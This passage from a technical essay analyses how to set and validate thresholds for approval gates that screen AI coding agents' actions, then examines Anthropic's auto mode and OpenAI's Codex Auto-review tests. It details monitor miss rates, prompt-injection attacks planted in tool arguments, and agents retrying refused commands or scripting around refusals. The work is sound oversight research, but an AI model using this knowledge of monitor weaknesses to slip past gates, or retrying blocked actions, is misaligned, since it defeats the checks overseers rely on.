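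If this is below 5%, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is under $\alpha$. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the highest rate that the data do not rule out in this way. It is exact for yes-or-no outcomes and doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation, which would be poor for so few misses.

For 4,999 labelled actions, the two methods compare as follows:

| Misses | Conformal risk control: (misses + 1)/5,000 | 95% upper bound |
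|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.060% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.095% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.126% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.155% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.183% |

With a target of 0.1%, conformal risk control permits four misses and the exact bound permits one. With all 20,000 actions, they permit 19 and 12. The threshold of 0.5 produces 19 misses, which shows with 95% confidence only that the allowed-harm rate is below 0.14%.

### Which promise to make

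A vendor might calibrate a separate gate for each of 1,000 similar customers, using 4,999 labelled actions from each. If it allows four misses in each sample, the average allowed-harm rate across customers will be 0.1%, but about 440 customers will have a rate above 0.1% and about 30 will have a rate above 0.2%. If it allows only one miss, the average will fall to 0.04%, and about 40 customers will have a rate above 0.1%.

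A guarantee that holds on average is reasonable for this vendor, because thresholds that are too loose for some customers offset those that are too strict for others. It is especially reasonable if the vendor recalibrates often and the harms are recoverable. The infrastructure company should prefer the 95% bound, because it sets one threshold and may keep it for months, and an unlucky sample would affect it for that whole time.

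The firmer promise requires more flags. To get from 19 misses to 12, the company has to lower the threshold until it catches seven of the 15 harmful actions that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. If those 15 are spread evenly among the 1,400 actions in that range, the gate will raise about 650 more flags over four weeks, on top of the present 600. At 5 dollars per needless block, that is about 460 dollars for each additional harmful action caught, so the change would be barely worthwhile if a harm costs 500 dollars. A threshold of 0.3, the cheapest in the earlier comparison, misses only four harmful actions and passes both tests easily.

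With either promise, the number of missed harmful actions will vary from month to month. Even if the company knew the allowed-harm rate was exactly 0.1%, it should expect from 12 to 29 missed actions among the next 20,000.

### How many actions the sample needs

If the gate misses nothing in the sample, the exact bound reduces to a short formula. The smallest sample that shows a rate below $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$ is

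$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

which is about $3/\alpha$ at 95% confidence. The company therefore needs 2,995 actions with no misses to bound the allowed-harm rate at 0.1%. To bound the miss rate at 10%, it needs only 29 actions, but all of them must be harmful ones that the gate caught. At a base rate of 0.275%, it takes about 10,500 actions to collect 29 harmful ones.

Every miss raises the requirement:

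| Misses in the sample | Actions needed to bound allowed harm at 0.1% | Harmful actions needed to bound the miss rate at 10% | Total actions needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29 | 10,500 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 46 | 16,700 |
| 2 | 6,290 | 61 | 22,200 |
| 4 | 9,150 | 89 | 32,400 |

With 55 harmful actions in its sample, the company can show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% if the gate misses one of them, but not if it misses two. The threshold of 0.3 misses four. That meets a 10% limit on the expected miss rate, but at 95% confidence it shows only that the miss rate is below 16%.

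These are minimum sizes. With exactly 29 harmful actions, a gate with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, has only a 23% chance of catching them all. To give such a gate an 80% chance of passing, the company would need roughly 190 harmful actions and would have to allow several misses. At 700 actions a day, collecting them would take more than three months. The company can add invented harmful cases to reach that number, but the bound then applies to harm of the invented kind.

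The problem is worse with a safer agent, because it produces fewer harmful actions to test the gate on. At Astra's rate of severe flags, finding even 29 cases would take over 46,000 tasks.

### Targets that are met without a gate

If a company sets the allowed-harm target above the base rate, the calculation produces a useless gate that never stops anything. Suppose the infrastructure company aimed for 0.3%. Allowing everything would mean 55 misses, and 56/20,001 is 0.28%, which meets the target. Conformal risk control selects the loosest threshold that meets the target, so it would set the threshold above every score.

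The mathematics is correct, since the agent already meets the company's target without a gate. The company should therefore compare the target with the base rate before calculating a threshold. A target that requires a gate now can also stop requiring one if the agent improves. To meet a limit of 0.1%, the gate must catch about two thirds of the present agent's harm, but it would not need to catch any from a better agent with a base rate of 0.05%.

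A company that wants the gate to catch harm however rare it is should limit the miss rate instead. Using a smaller allowed-harm target would not avoid the need for data. If the target were a tenth of the present base rate, or 0.0275%, the company would need about 10,900 actions without a miss to show that the allowed-harm rate is below it. It would need almost as many actions to collect 29 harmful ones.

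### Trying many settings on one sample

A 95% bound has a 5% chance of approving a gate that just fails the target. If a company tests many gates on the same sample, these chances add up. Angelopoulos and Bates give the calculation for independent tests: with $N$ unacceptable settings, the probability of approving at least one is

$$1-(1-\delta)^N$$

For 20 settings and $\delta$ = 5%, this probability is 64% if the tests are independent. Tests on the same actions are not independent, so the probability is usually lower, but the company can't rely on that.

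Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn this problem into a general method for choosing a setting:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that its risk exceeds $\alpha$, and calculate a p-value, the probability of results at least as good as those observed if the hypothesis were true.
3. Reject hypotheses with a procedure that keeps the total chance of any wrong rejection below $\delta$.
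4. Use any of the settings whose hypotheses were rejected, for instance the one with the fewest false alarms.

The simplest procedure for step 3 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. If the infrastructure company compares 20 wordings of a checking model's instructions, each must pass at a level of 0.25% instead of 5%. With 20,000 actions and a target of 0.1%, the company can accept a wording with at most eight misses instead of 12. With 4,999 actions, even a wording with zero misses would fail.

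Thresholds on a single score don't need this correction, because the company can test them from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. *Learn then Test* shows that this procedure, called fixed sequence testing, keeps the chance of any wrong approval below $\delta$ without dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. It works because the order is fixed and the company can approve an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one passes. The company must choose the order without looking at the calibration data. That is easy for score thresholds, but wordings usually have no obvious order, since one may catch deletions that another misses and vice versa.

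*Learn then Test* doesn't require the loss to fall as the gate becomes stricter, and it can control several risks at once. For example, a company could require an allowed-harm rate below 0.1% and a false-alarm rate below 5%, and accept only settings that pass both tests. If no setting passes, either the classifier isn't good enough or the sample is too small to show that it is.

The choice of p-value makes a large difference for rare harm. The easiest one in Angelopoulos and Bates's introduction comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

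$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha - \hat{R})^2}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the observed rate, if it is below $\alpha$. With 4,999 actions and no misses, this gives 0.99, so it provides no evidence at all that the rate is below 0.1%. It would take about 1.5 million actions without a miss to pass. *Learn then Test* uses a much stronger p-value that works for any loss between 0 and 1, but with one miss among 4,999 actions it still gives 0.09, which fails. The exact binomial probability is 0.04, which passes. A company whose loss is simply harm or no harm should therefore use the exact calculation, and not copy the Hoeffding formula from a code sample.

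*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses *Learn then Test* to decide when a language model can stop reasoning about a problem. The model stops if its confidence stays below one threshold, because more work would probably be wasted, or if it rises above another, because the answer can then be trusted. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all three models compared met their accuracy targets, but one that stated its confidence in words met them in coarse steps because it used only a few distinct values. A gate has the same problem if its checker's scores are nearly always 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. It then has only a few useful thresholds, and the loosest one that meets the target may be much stricter than necessary.

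Wang and colleagues call their procedure conformal risk control, although they guarantee that the risk stays below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone whether a published threshold comes with a guarantee on the average risk or one that holds at a stated confidence level.

### Keeping the tuning data separate

A company can't set the threshold on the same actions it used to train the classifier. Suppose the classifier has memorised the 55 harmful actions and gives each of them a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. On those data, a threshold of 0.5 produces no misses and no false alarms, and it satisfies every formula above. But the next harmful action would score 0 and pass the gate. Exchangeability fails because the classifier was trained on the calibration actions but not on future ones.

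Real classifiers memorise less completely, but the bias is in the same direction. The bias also affects gates that nobody has trained. If engineers read the 19 missed actions and rewrite the checker's instructions until it catches them, they have used those actions for tuning. Zero misses on the same 20,000 actions would then confirm that the engineers fixed the failures they knew about, but couldn't support a bound on the failures they haven't seen.

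The usual solution is to tune on one part of the data and calibrate on the other. With 55 harmful actions, an even split leaves 27 or 28 for calibration, just short of the 29 needed to bound the miss rate at 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe cross-conformal methods, which rotate the parts so that each action is used for both tuning and calibration, but these require retraining the classifier several times. For a gate based on instructions, it is probably easier to tune on the existing log and calibrate on the next few weeks of actions.

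Splitting the data can also replace the correction for comparing many candidates. The company could compare 20 wordings on 10,000 of its actions, choose the best, and test only that one on the other 10,000. It could then accept four misses, the same rate as the eight in 20,000 that the Bonferroni correction allows. It could also try any number of further wordings on the first half.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

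When the threshold is a quantile of the sample's scores, the sample size limits how low a false-alarm rate the company can promise. With 999 harmless actions, the lowest rate it can promise is 1 in 1,000, which it gets by setting the threshold above the highest score. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs 9,999 harmless actions. The company could instead use extreme-value theory, which fits a curve to the highest scores and extends it beyond them.

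The method relies on a theorem that Balkema and de Haan, and separately Pickands, proved in the 1970s. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which scores exceed a high level $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(S > u + y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape, with a larger $\xi$ meaning that extreme scores are more common. If a share $p_u$ of harmless actions score above $u$, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ is

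$$t = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

Scores that run from 0 to 1 tend to bunch up near 1, so it is common to convert them to log-odds first.

The threshold depends heavily on $\xi$, which is hard to estimate. Suppose the company fits the curve to the top 100 of its 999 harmless scores, so that $p_u$ is about 10%, and wants a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The threshold is $6.9\sigma$ above $u$ if $\xi$ is 0 (using the formula's limit), $14.9\sigma$ above if $\xi$ is 0.2, and $3.7\sigma$ above if $\xi$ is −0.2. With 100 scores, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so an estimate of 0 is compatible with all three values. If the company used the threshold for $\xi$ = 0 and the true value was 0.2, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.13%, 13 times the target.

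The theorem also assumes that the scores are continuous and that the tail continues smoothly beyond the data. The first assumption is false for a checker that returns only a few round numbers. The second is false if some rare kind of harmless work, such as an annual replacement of security certificates, scores far higher than anything in the sample. Unlike the quantile method, the fit has no guarantee for a finite sample, so the company would notice the error only when the alarms started.

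The fit is even less suitable for missed harm, because the company would have to fit it to the lowest-scoring harmful actions, and only four of those scored below 0.3. For false alarms, the company seldom needs a fit. It has 19,945 harmless actions, so it can use the plain quantile for any target down to 0.005%, or about one false alarm a month.

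## Thresholds for single actions, parts of actions and whole runs

The infrastructure company's agent took its 20,000 actions in runs, where a run is everything it does on one ticket, but the calculations so far treat each action as independent evidence. Suppose there were 1,000 runs of 20 actions each. If the agent misreads a ticket at the start, several of its later actions may be harmful for that one reason, and the classifier may underrate all of them. Counting these actions as independent evidence makes the company too confident in its threshold.

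### How many cases a sample contains

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If $n$ actions come from runs of $m$ actions each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the losses of two actions in the same run, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent actions. The correlation is 0 if the actions in a run are unrelated and 1 if they all share the same outcome. For 5,000 actions from 50 runs, the formula gives:

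| Correlation within a run | Independent actions the sample is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 460 |
| 0.5 | 99 |
| 1 | 50 |

A correlation of 0.01 halves the effective sample size, and a correlation of 0.1 brings it much nearer to 50 cases than to 5,000. The company could estimate the correlation from its labelled runs, but the estimate would be poor with only a handful of misses.

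Counting runs is safer than counting actions. If the gate missed nothing in 5,000 independent actions, the company could say with 95% confidence that the allowed-harm rate is below 0.06%. If those actions came from 50 runs, it can only say that fewer than 5.8% of runs contain a missed harmful action. It could support the stronger claim by labelling one random action from each of 5,000 runs of similar length, but the reviewers would then have to read the history of 5,000 tickets instead of 50.

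### From a rate per action to a rate per run

A person who supervises an agent mostly cares how often a run gets interrupted. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tests a guard on recorded runs of multi-agent systems, points out that a single false alarm can flag an otherwise compliant run. If each of $n$ actions independently has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

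$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A gate with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action interrupts 55% of harmless runs with 200 gated actions each. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.026%. The infrastructure gate's rate of 2.8% would interrupt more than 40% of runs, even though they have only 20 actions each.

False alarms are seldom independent, and dependence usually lowers the share of runs that have at least one. If 0.4% of actions set off false alarms, a run of 200 actions has 0.8 on average, whether or not the alarms are independent. If they always came in groups of four within a run, 20% of runs would have false alarms. In theory, the share could be as low as 0.4%, if every action in an affected run set off a false alarm, or as high as 80%, if no run had more than one.

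The upper figure is an example of the union bound, which limits the chance of at least one error to the sum of the chances at each step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) uses it to turn guarantees for single steps into one for a whole chain. To keep the chance of a false interruption below 5% over 200 actions, however the errors are related, each action may have a false-alarm rate of 0.025%. If errors are independent, the allowed rate is almost the same, at 0.026%, so the bound is much stricter than necessary only when errors cluster.

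Errors at different steps often occur together. Li tested a two-step security system in which a language model classifies network traffic and then names the type of attack. Across six models and two datasets, the correlation between errors at the two steps averaged 0.30. Further tests suggested that the errors were correlated because some cases were hard at both steps, not because the same model handled both. A gate's false alarms probably occur together too, since a run with unusual but legitimate work is likely to set off several.

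The same dependence is a disadvantage when harm takes several steps. Suppose an agent can leak a customer list only by copying a credential, opening a connection and sending the file, and the gate misses each harmful action 35% of the time. If its errors are independent, it would miss all three steps 4.3% of the time. If it misses them for a shared reason, it could miss all three up to 35% of the time. Li proves more generally that positive dependence lowers the chance of failure when one error is enough to cause it, and raises that chance when every part must fail.

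*DreamGuard* (2026) describes actions that appear harmless on their own but, combined with earlier steps in the run, contribute to a dangerous outcome. A threshold on scores for individual actions can't catch these without too many false alarms, so *DreamGuard* scores the proposed action and the run up to that point.

### Limits on repeated denials

A limit on repeated denials adds a second threshold to the one for single actions. Codex interrupts its agent after three denials in a row, and Claude Code has a similar limit. If errors are independent and the gate wrongly denies 0.4% of harmless actions, about one in 79,000 harmless runs of 200 actions would have three false denials in a row.

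But a refused agent may retry a similar command, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did, and the gate may refuse that too. If each false denial has a 50% chance of leading to another, about 18% of harmless runs reach the limit. So the company can't work out the effect of such a limit from the false-alarm rate for single actions.

The limit matters most when an agent keeps attempting something harmful. If the infrastructure gate has an independent 65% chance of catching each attempt, an agent that makes ten attempts will get at least one through 99% of the time. Stopping the agent after three denials in a row reduces this to 73%, which is still far too high, so the limit can't compensate for a weak classifier. If the attempts are nearly identical, the gate will probably give them similar scores and refuse them all, in which case the limit mainly saves time.

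### A separate limit for each kind of argument

A whole action can also be too large a unit for a single threshold. A payment call contains an amount, an account number and perhaps a message. Hidden text in an email may do little harm if it changes the message, but changing the account number sends the money to a thief. *CORA* (2026) controls the rate of harmful actions that a phone-operating agent executes, but doesn't separate the parts of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each kind of argument in a tool call.

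The researchers sort arguments into roles, such as targets (recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content. An argument counts as violated if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intent. Each argument's score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. The gate allows arguments that score at or below the threshold for their role. They set each role's threshold by applying conformal risk control to arguments of that role alone.

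They do this because an average over all arguments can hide a dangerous one. Suppose 120 of 1,000 arguments are targets, and the gate lets through ten violations. The overall rate is 1%, but if all ten are targets, the rate for targets is 8.3%. In general, if a role makes up a share $p_r$ of all arguments, an overall limit of $\alpha$ allows a violation rate in that role of up to

$$\frac{\alpha}{p_r}$$

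Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in the data. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, a gate with an overall limit of 10% let through violations in only 2.9% of arguments, but these included every target that had been attacked.

Rahman and colleagues used recorded runs from six real language models, none of them recent, on two sets of simulated tasks with hidden malicious instructions. Each model's calibration set contained 145 to 531 target arguments, enough for a 1% limit, and the violation rate for targets stayed between 0.0% and 0.3%. Each set had only 0 to 22 credentials, so the researchers pooled them with targets and commands. The resulting guarantee covers only the pooled average, which could hide credential violations. A separate 1% guarantee for credentials would require about 300 credential arguments, and the researchers had about 91 across all six models.

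The gate reduced the share of tasks the models completed from 35.1% to 9.9% when it rejected every call with a flagged argument, and to 25.2% when it replaced the flagged value with a trusted one. With a gate that had one overall limit, the models completed more tasks (27.4% with rejection and 35.0% with replacement), but 6% of attacks succeeded, compared with none for the gate with separate roles. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of separate roles, because the overall limit was 10% and the limit for targets was much tighter. In a fairer test, every method was set to allow a 1% violation rate on targets. Every method with a single threshold exceeded that rate for at least one model, although this test used a score whose inputs included the attacker's text.

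The thresholds also carried over to other models and kinds of attack, staying within a 2% limit in all eight conditions. Fixed thresholds for each role, set without the conformal correction, did equally well, so the robustness came from separating the roles.

The guarantee assumes that arguments of the same role are independent, but several may come from one run. Rahman and colleagues suggest either keeping one random argument per role from each run, or counting a run as a failure if any argument of that role fails. Attackers had also targeted 85% to 94% of the target arguments in the test. If attacks are much rarer in ordinary work, a 1% limit may not require a gate, so calibrating only on attacked arguments would be better. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that chooses the wrong tool, omits a necessary action or does things in the wrong order, because every argument could still be what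 the user asked for.

### Thresholds on completed runs

A company that cares about such failures can make the whole run its unit. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give each step a risk score $S_j$ and combine the scores into one for the run:

$$S = 1 - \prod_{j}(1-S_j)$$

The system accepts a run if this score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by searching again or asking a person. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which any step failed. Conformal risk control then keeps the expected share of runs that are both accepted and faulty below the limit. The actions in a run can depend on one another in any way, as long as complete runs are exchangeable.

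The combined score grows with the length of the run. Two hundred steps that each score 0.01 give a total of 0.87, which is higher than the total for a short run with one step at 0.8 and the rest at zero. The alternative in the same paper is a weighted average, but that could dilute the score of a single dangerous step.

A more serious limitation for a gate is that a threshold on completed runs applies only after the agent has already deleted the storage volume. Such a threshold suits work that can wait, such as an answer to a customer or a code change that nobody has merged. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run partway through. Under their assumptions, the chance that the alarm ever goes off while the risk is acceptable stays below a chosen level, however often the system checks. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the alarm goes off before harm occurs.

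The method is also meant to handle changes in the agent's tools or the documents it retrieves. It gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones and adds a margin for the remaining difference. This margin depends on quantities that the company has to estimate. In the paper's check, the median margin after the change was 0.675, compared with a risk limit of 0.08. The formal guarantee was therefore nearly uninformative, and the paper describes the margin as a warning score.

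The tests used simulated data and scripted agents, without any language-model calls. In the most realistic test, a program retrieved passages from a public question-answering dataset, sometimes used a counting tool, and gave an answer. The paper doesn't report the number of calibration runs, only that the weighted set was equivalent to about 321 runs. After retrieval and tool use became harder, a threshold based on the final answer alone accepted faulty runs in 35.5% of all tasks. The rate was 22.9% for a threshold on whole runs without the adjustment for change, and 5.5% for the full method, below the 8% limit.

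To keep faulty accepted runs within the limit, which applies to their share of all tasks, the full method intervened in 86.4% of tasks. It accepted the other 13.6%. Faulty accepted runs were 5.5% of all tasks, which met the limit, but they were about 40% of the runs the method accepted, so someone who received an accepted answer would have had little reason to trust it.

### How a block changes the rest of the run

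All these thresholds come from runs recorded without a live gate. Once a gate blocks an action, the agent reads the refusal and does something else, so a recorded run is a reliable guide only up to the first action the gate would have stopped. The company can use its shadow log to count how many runs the gate would interrupt and how many harmful actions it would miss before its first intervention. That is enough if the gate ends the run at the first flag, but if the agent is allowed to continue, the company can't tell from the log what would happen next.

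*AgentGuard* (2026) compared a coding agent with and without learned guardrails. In 55 of 300 executions, an intervention stopped the agent from completing some harmless work that it could have done safely. The reviewers also had a category for abnormal behaviour introduced by the guardrails.

Control engineers face the same problem with safety margins for robots and vehicles. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls it endogenous distribution shift: engineers calculate a margin from data collected without one, and other agents then react to the more cautious behaviour the margin produces. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that a threshold calibrated under one control policy isn't directly valid for the next. Recalibrating on new data changes the policy again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)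 addresses this circular dependence by bounding how much each update can change the scores.

Such a bound would be hard to justify for a language-model agent, which might respond to a refusal by giving up or by writing a script to get around it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the calibration data to account for the choice of a new policy. But reweighting a shadow log can't show how the agent would respond to the gate's refusals, because the log contains no such responses.

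### Testing each threshold on whole tasks

The most direct solution is to run the agent again at every threshold. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that decides at each step whether to act alone or ask an expert. A predictor estimates how far the robot's planned movement is from the one an expert would make. If the estimate is above the threshold, the expert supplies the movement.

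The researchers couldn't calculate the effect of a new threshold from old recordings, because one corrected movement changes what the robot sees afterwards. A stricter threshold might even lead to fewer requests for help, if an early correction prevents later trouble. They therefore chose ten candidate thresholds and ran the robot on 200 whole calibration tasks with each. For each threshold, they counted the failed tasks and applied the exact binomial test with a Bonferroni correction. Among the thresholds that passed, they chose the one with the fewest requests for help. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the share of failed tasks stays below the chosen limit on new tasks of the same kind.

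The robot and its surroundings were simulated, and a separately trained model served as the expert. Three robot models were each tested on four sets of tasks. Success rates reached their targets in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the other achieved 78.9% against a target of 80%. The targets were modest, from 35% to 80%, and the robots asked for help at 14% to 66% of steps. With one of the robot models, the robot completed 72.0% of tasks on average when it used the method to decide when to ask, compared with 65.5% when it asked equally often but at random.

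The results fit the guarantee less well than one would expect from the count of 11. With a failure limit of 20% and ten candidates, a threshold can pass only if at most 25 of the 200 calibration tasks (12.5%) fail. In the three task sets with this limit, 17% to 21% of test tasks failed under the chosen thresholds. When the researchers used only 50 calibration tasks, a threshold could pass with at most two failures (4%), yet the test failure rates were about the same. The calibration tasks may have been easier than the test tasks, in which case the two sets weren't exchangeable.

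The guarantee covers failure to complete a task, not harm, so a robot that puts the bowl on the cabinet but breaks a glass on the way counts as a success. The guarantee also applies only to the robot's memory as it was at calibration. When Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to that memory, the robot's behaviour changed even though the model was the same, so they recalibrated on fresh tasks after every addition. An infrastructure agent that keeps notes from one ticket to the next would also need recalibration on fresh tasks each time it adds a note.

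The infrastructure company could follow this procedure in a copied environment, counting a run as a failure if the gate lets any harmful action through. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail, while comparing ten thresholds, it would need 528 tickets without a failure at the threshold it chooses. It has 1,000 tickets and can run the same 528 at each threshold, for a total of 5,280 runs. At 20 actions per run and one minute per action, judging the actions would take 1,760 hours. Automatic checks of the copy after each run, such as whether every live database still exists, would greatly reduce this time, but only for the kinds of harm the engineers thought to check for.

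## How Anthropic and OpenAI tested the gates in their coding agents

Anthropic released its gate, auto mode, in Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review in Codex a month later. In both, a model decides whether to approve actions that the user would otherwise be asked to approve. Each company wrote instructions for the model, measured its errors on test cases the company had chosen, and judged whether the results were good enough. As far as their published accounts show, neither company calculated a threshold from a labelled sample.

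### The two stages of auto mode

In auto mode, many of Claude Code's actions never reach the classifier. The gate allows file reads and searches because they are on a fixed list of safe tools, and edits to files inside the project because a developer can review them later with version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which checks them against more than twenty rules covering irreversible deletion, sending data outside the company, weakening security, and interfering with other people's work.

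The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that its justifications can't influence the decision, and removes the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When the engineers included both, the classifier did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When they gave it only the tool calls, it missed fewer harmful actions than with any other input tested, but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

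In the first stage, the classifier answers yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the second stage reads the same text with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning, and the second verdict decides. The gate therefore blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Anthropic measured the effect on three test sets:

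| | False alarms on 10,000 logged employee actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose stage one flags a share $f_1$ of harmless actions and misses a share $m_1$ of harmful ones. Stage two then releases a share $c$ of the harmless actions it receives and a share $d$ of the harmful ones. The error rates of the whole gate are

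$$f = f_1(1-c), \qquad m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,d$$

Stage two can only release actions that stage one has flagged, so it can't raise the false-alarm rate or lower the miss rate. Anthropic's figures imply that, of the flagged actions, it released about 95% of the harmless ones, 11% of the real overreaching ones and 4% of the synthetic leaks. Stage one missed 6.6% of the real overreaching actions, so Anthropic would have to change stage one, rather than reword stage two, to get the miss rate on them below that.

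This arrangement saves computing costs too, because the slow reasoning runs on only about one action in twelve.

The value of the second stage depends on how much a harmful action costs. If the same error rates held for the infrastructure agent in the invented example, stage one alone would raise about 1,700 false alarms in four weeks and miss three or four of the 55 harmful actions. Both stages together would raise about 80 false alarms and miss nine harmful actions. Adding stage two would remove about 280 false alarms for each additional harmful action missed. At 5 dollars per needless block, this saves money if a harmful action costs less than about 1,400 dollars. If it costs 10,000 dollars, the company would do better with stage one alone, provided that its engineers could cope with 1,700 interruptions.

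Anthropic makes needless blocks less disruptive by sending the agent the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way. The agent usually finds one without anyone having to step in. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to collect 20 false denials, so the second limit mainly affects very long sessions and agents that keep attempting things the gate refuses.

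### What 52 real actions can show

The gate missed nine of the 52 actions it should have blocked, a rate of 17% with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The estimate of the false-alarm rate is much more precise. The gate blocked 40 of 10,000 actions, which gives a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54%, although the uncertainty is larger if many of the actions came from the same sessions.

The 6.6% for stage one doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, since three misses in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Leaving out some of the cases can't explain it either, because no whole number of misses in 52 or fewer cases rounds to 6.6%. Anthropic most likely ran the classifier several times on each action and averaged the results, but this is an inference from the arithmetic. Repeated runs would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but the result would still be based on only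 52 actions.

More seriously, the engineers tuned stage one on the same 52 actions until it caught more of them than stage two. They also used these actions to compare different inputs for the classifier. The published miss rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the rates for new actions of the same kind. Anthropic says it tried to fix the most common type of miss by rewording the instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

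The false-alarm rate depends on how Anthropic counted the 10,000 logged actions. If it treated them all as harmless, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct. If the log had the infrastructure agent's base rate of 0.275%, it would contain about 27 harmful actions. A gate that catches 83% of them would make about 23 of the 40 blocks correctly. Anthropic also does not state whether the log included file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If these made up half the log, the false-alarm rate among the actions the classifier examines would be about 0.8%.

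The gate missed real actions at three times the rate it missed synthetic leaks, though the estimate for the leaks is more precise because there are 1,000 of them. This may be because users seldom say anything that could be mistaken for permission to leak data, while the right decision in the real cases often depended on whether a vague request covered a particular deletion.

### The August 2026 results

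When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, it published several new tests. In the study with paid testers, the gate blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the gate allowed, so having one of them check those commands would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and presumably nobody had asked for them. The test therefore provides little evidence about harder cases, in which the gate detects the danger but wrongly infers that the user agreed to it.

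For the second comparison, Anthropic had a model regrade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review. The sessions came from users who allow the use of their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Of those in auto mode, 2.4% did.

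These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose that six in every 10,000 sessions contained serious harm in both modes, and that the pipeline flagged those six along with some harmless ones. If it flagged 95 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if the pipeline flagged sessions for actions that auto mode had already blocked. Users also choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic could settle whether flagging explains the difference by publishing the number of harmful sessions per 10,000 in each mode. Separating the effect of the mode from the effect of users' choices would take an experiment that assigned the mode at random.

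For the third test, Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the gate again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved gate caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

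Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. If the gate had missed 12% of them at first, the changes imply a new rate of about 8%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate before and after, so the gate may have improved partly by becoming stricter. But strictness alone wouldn't make it miss attacks it used to catch, so unless those new misses are random variation between runs, the extra information must have changed which actions looked dangerous. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

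Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the gate is useful without slowing legitimate work. The figure can't show that, because false alarms alone could produce it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, about 10% of entirely harmless sessions would include a denial if each had 26 checked actions.

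### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI puts more of the burden on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can edit files in chosen folders and run local commands but has no network access by default. The reviewer examines only requests to do something outside those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so nobody reviewed them.
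- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven.
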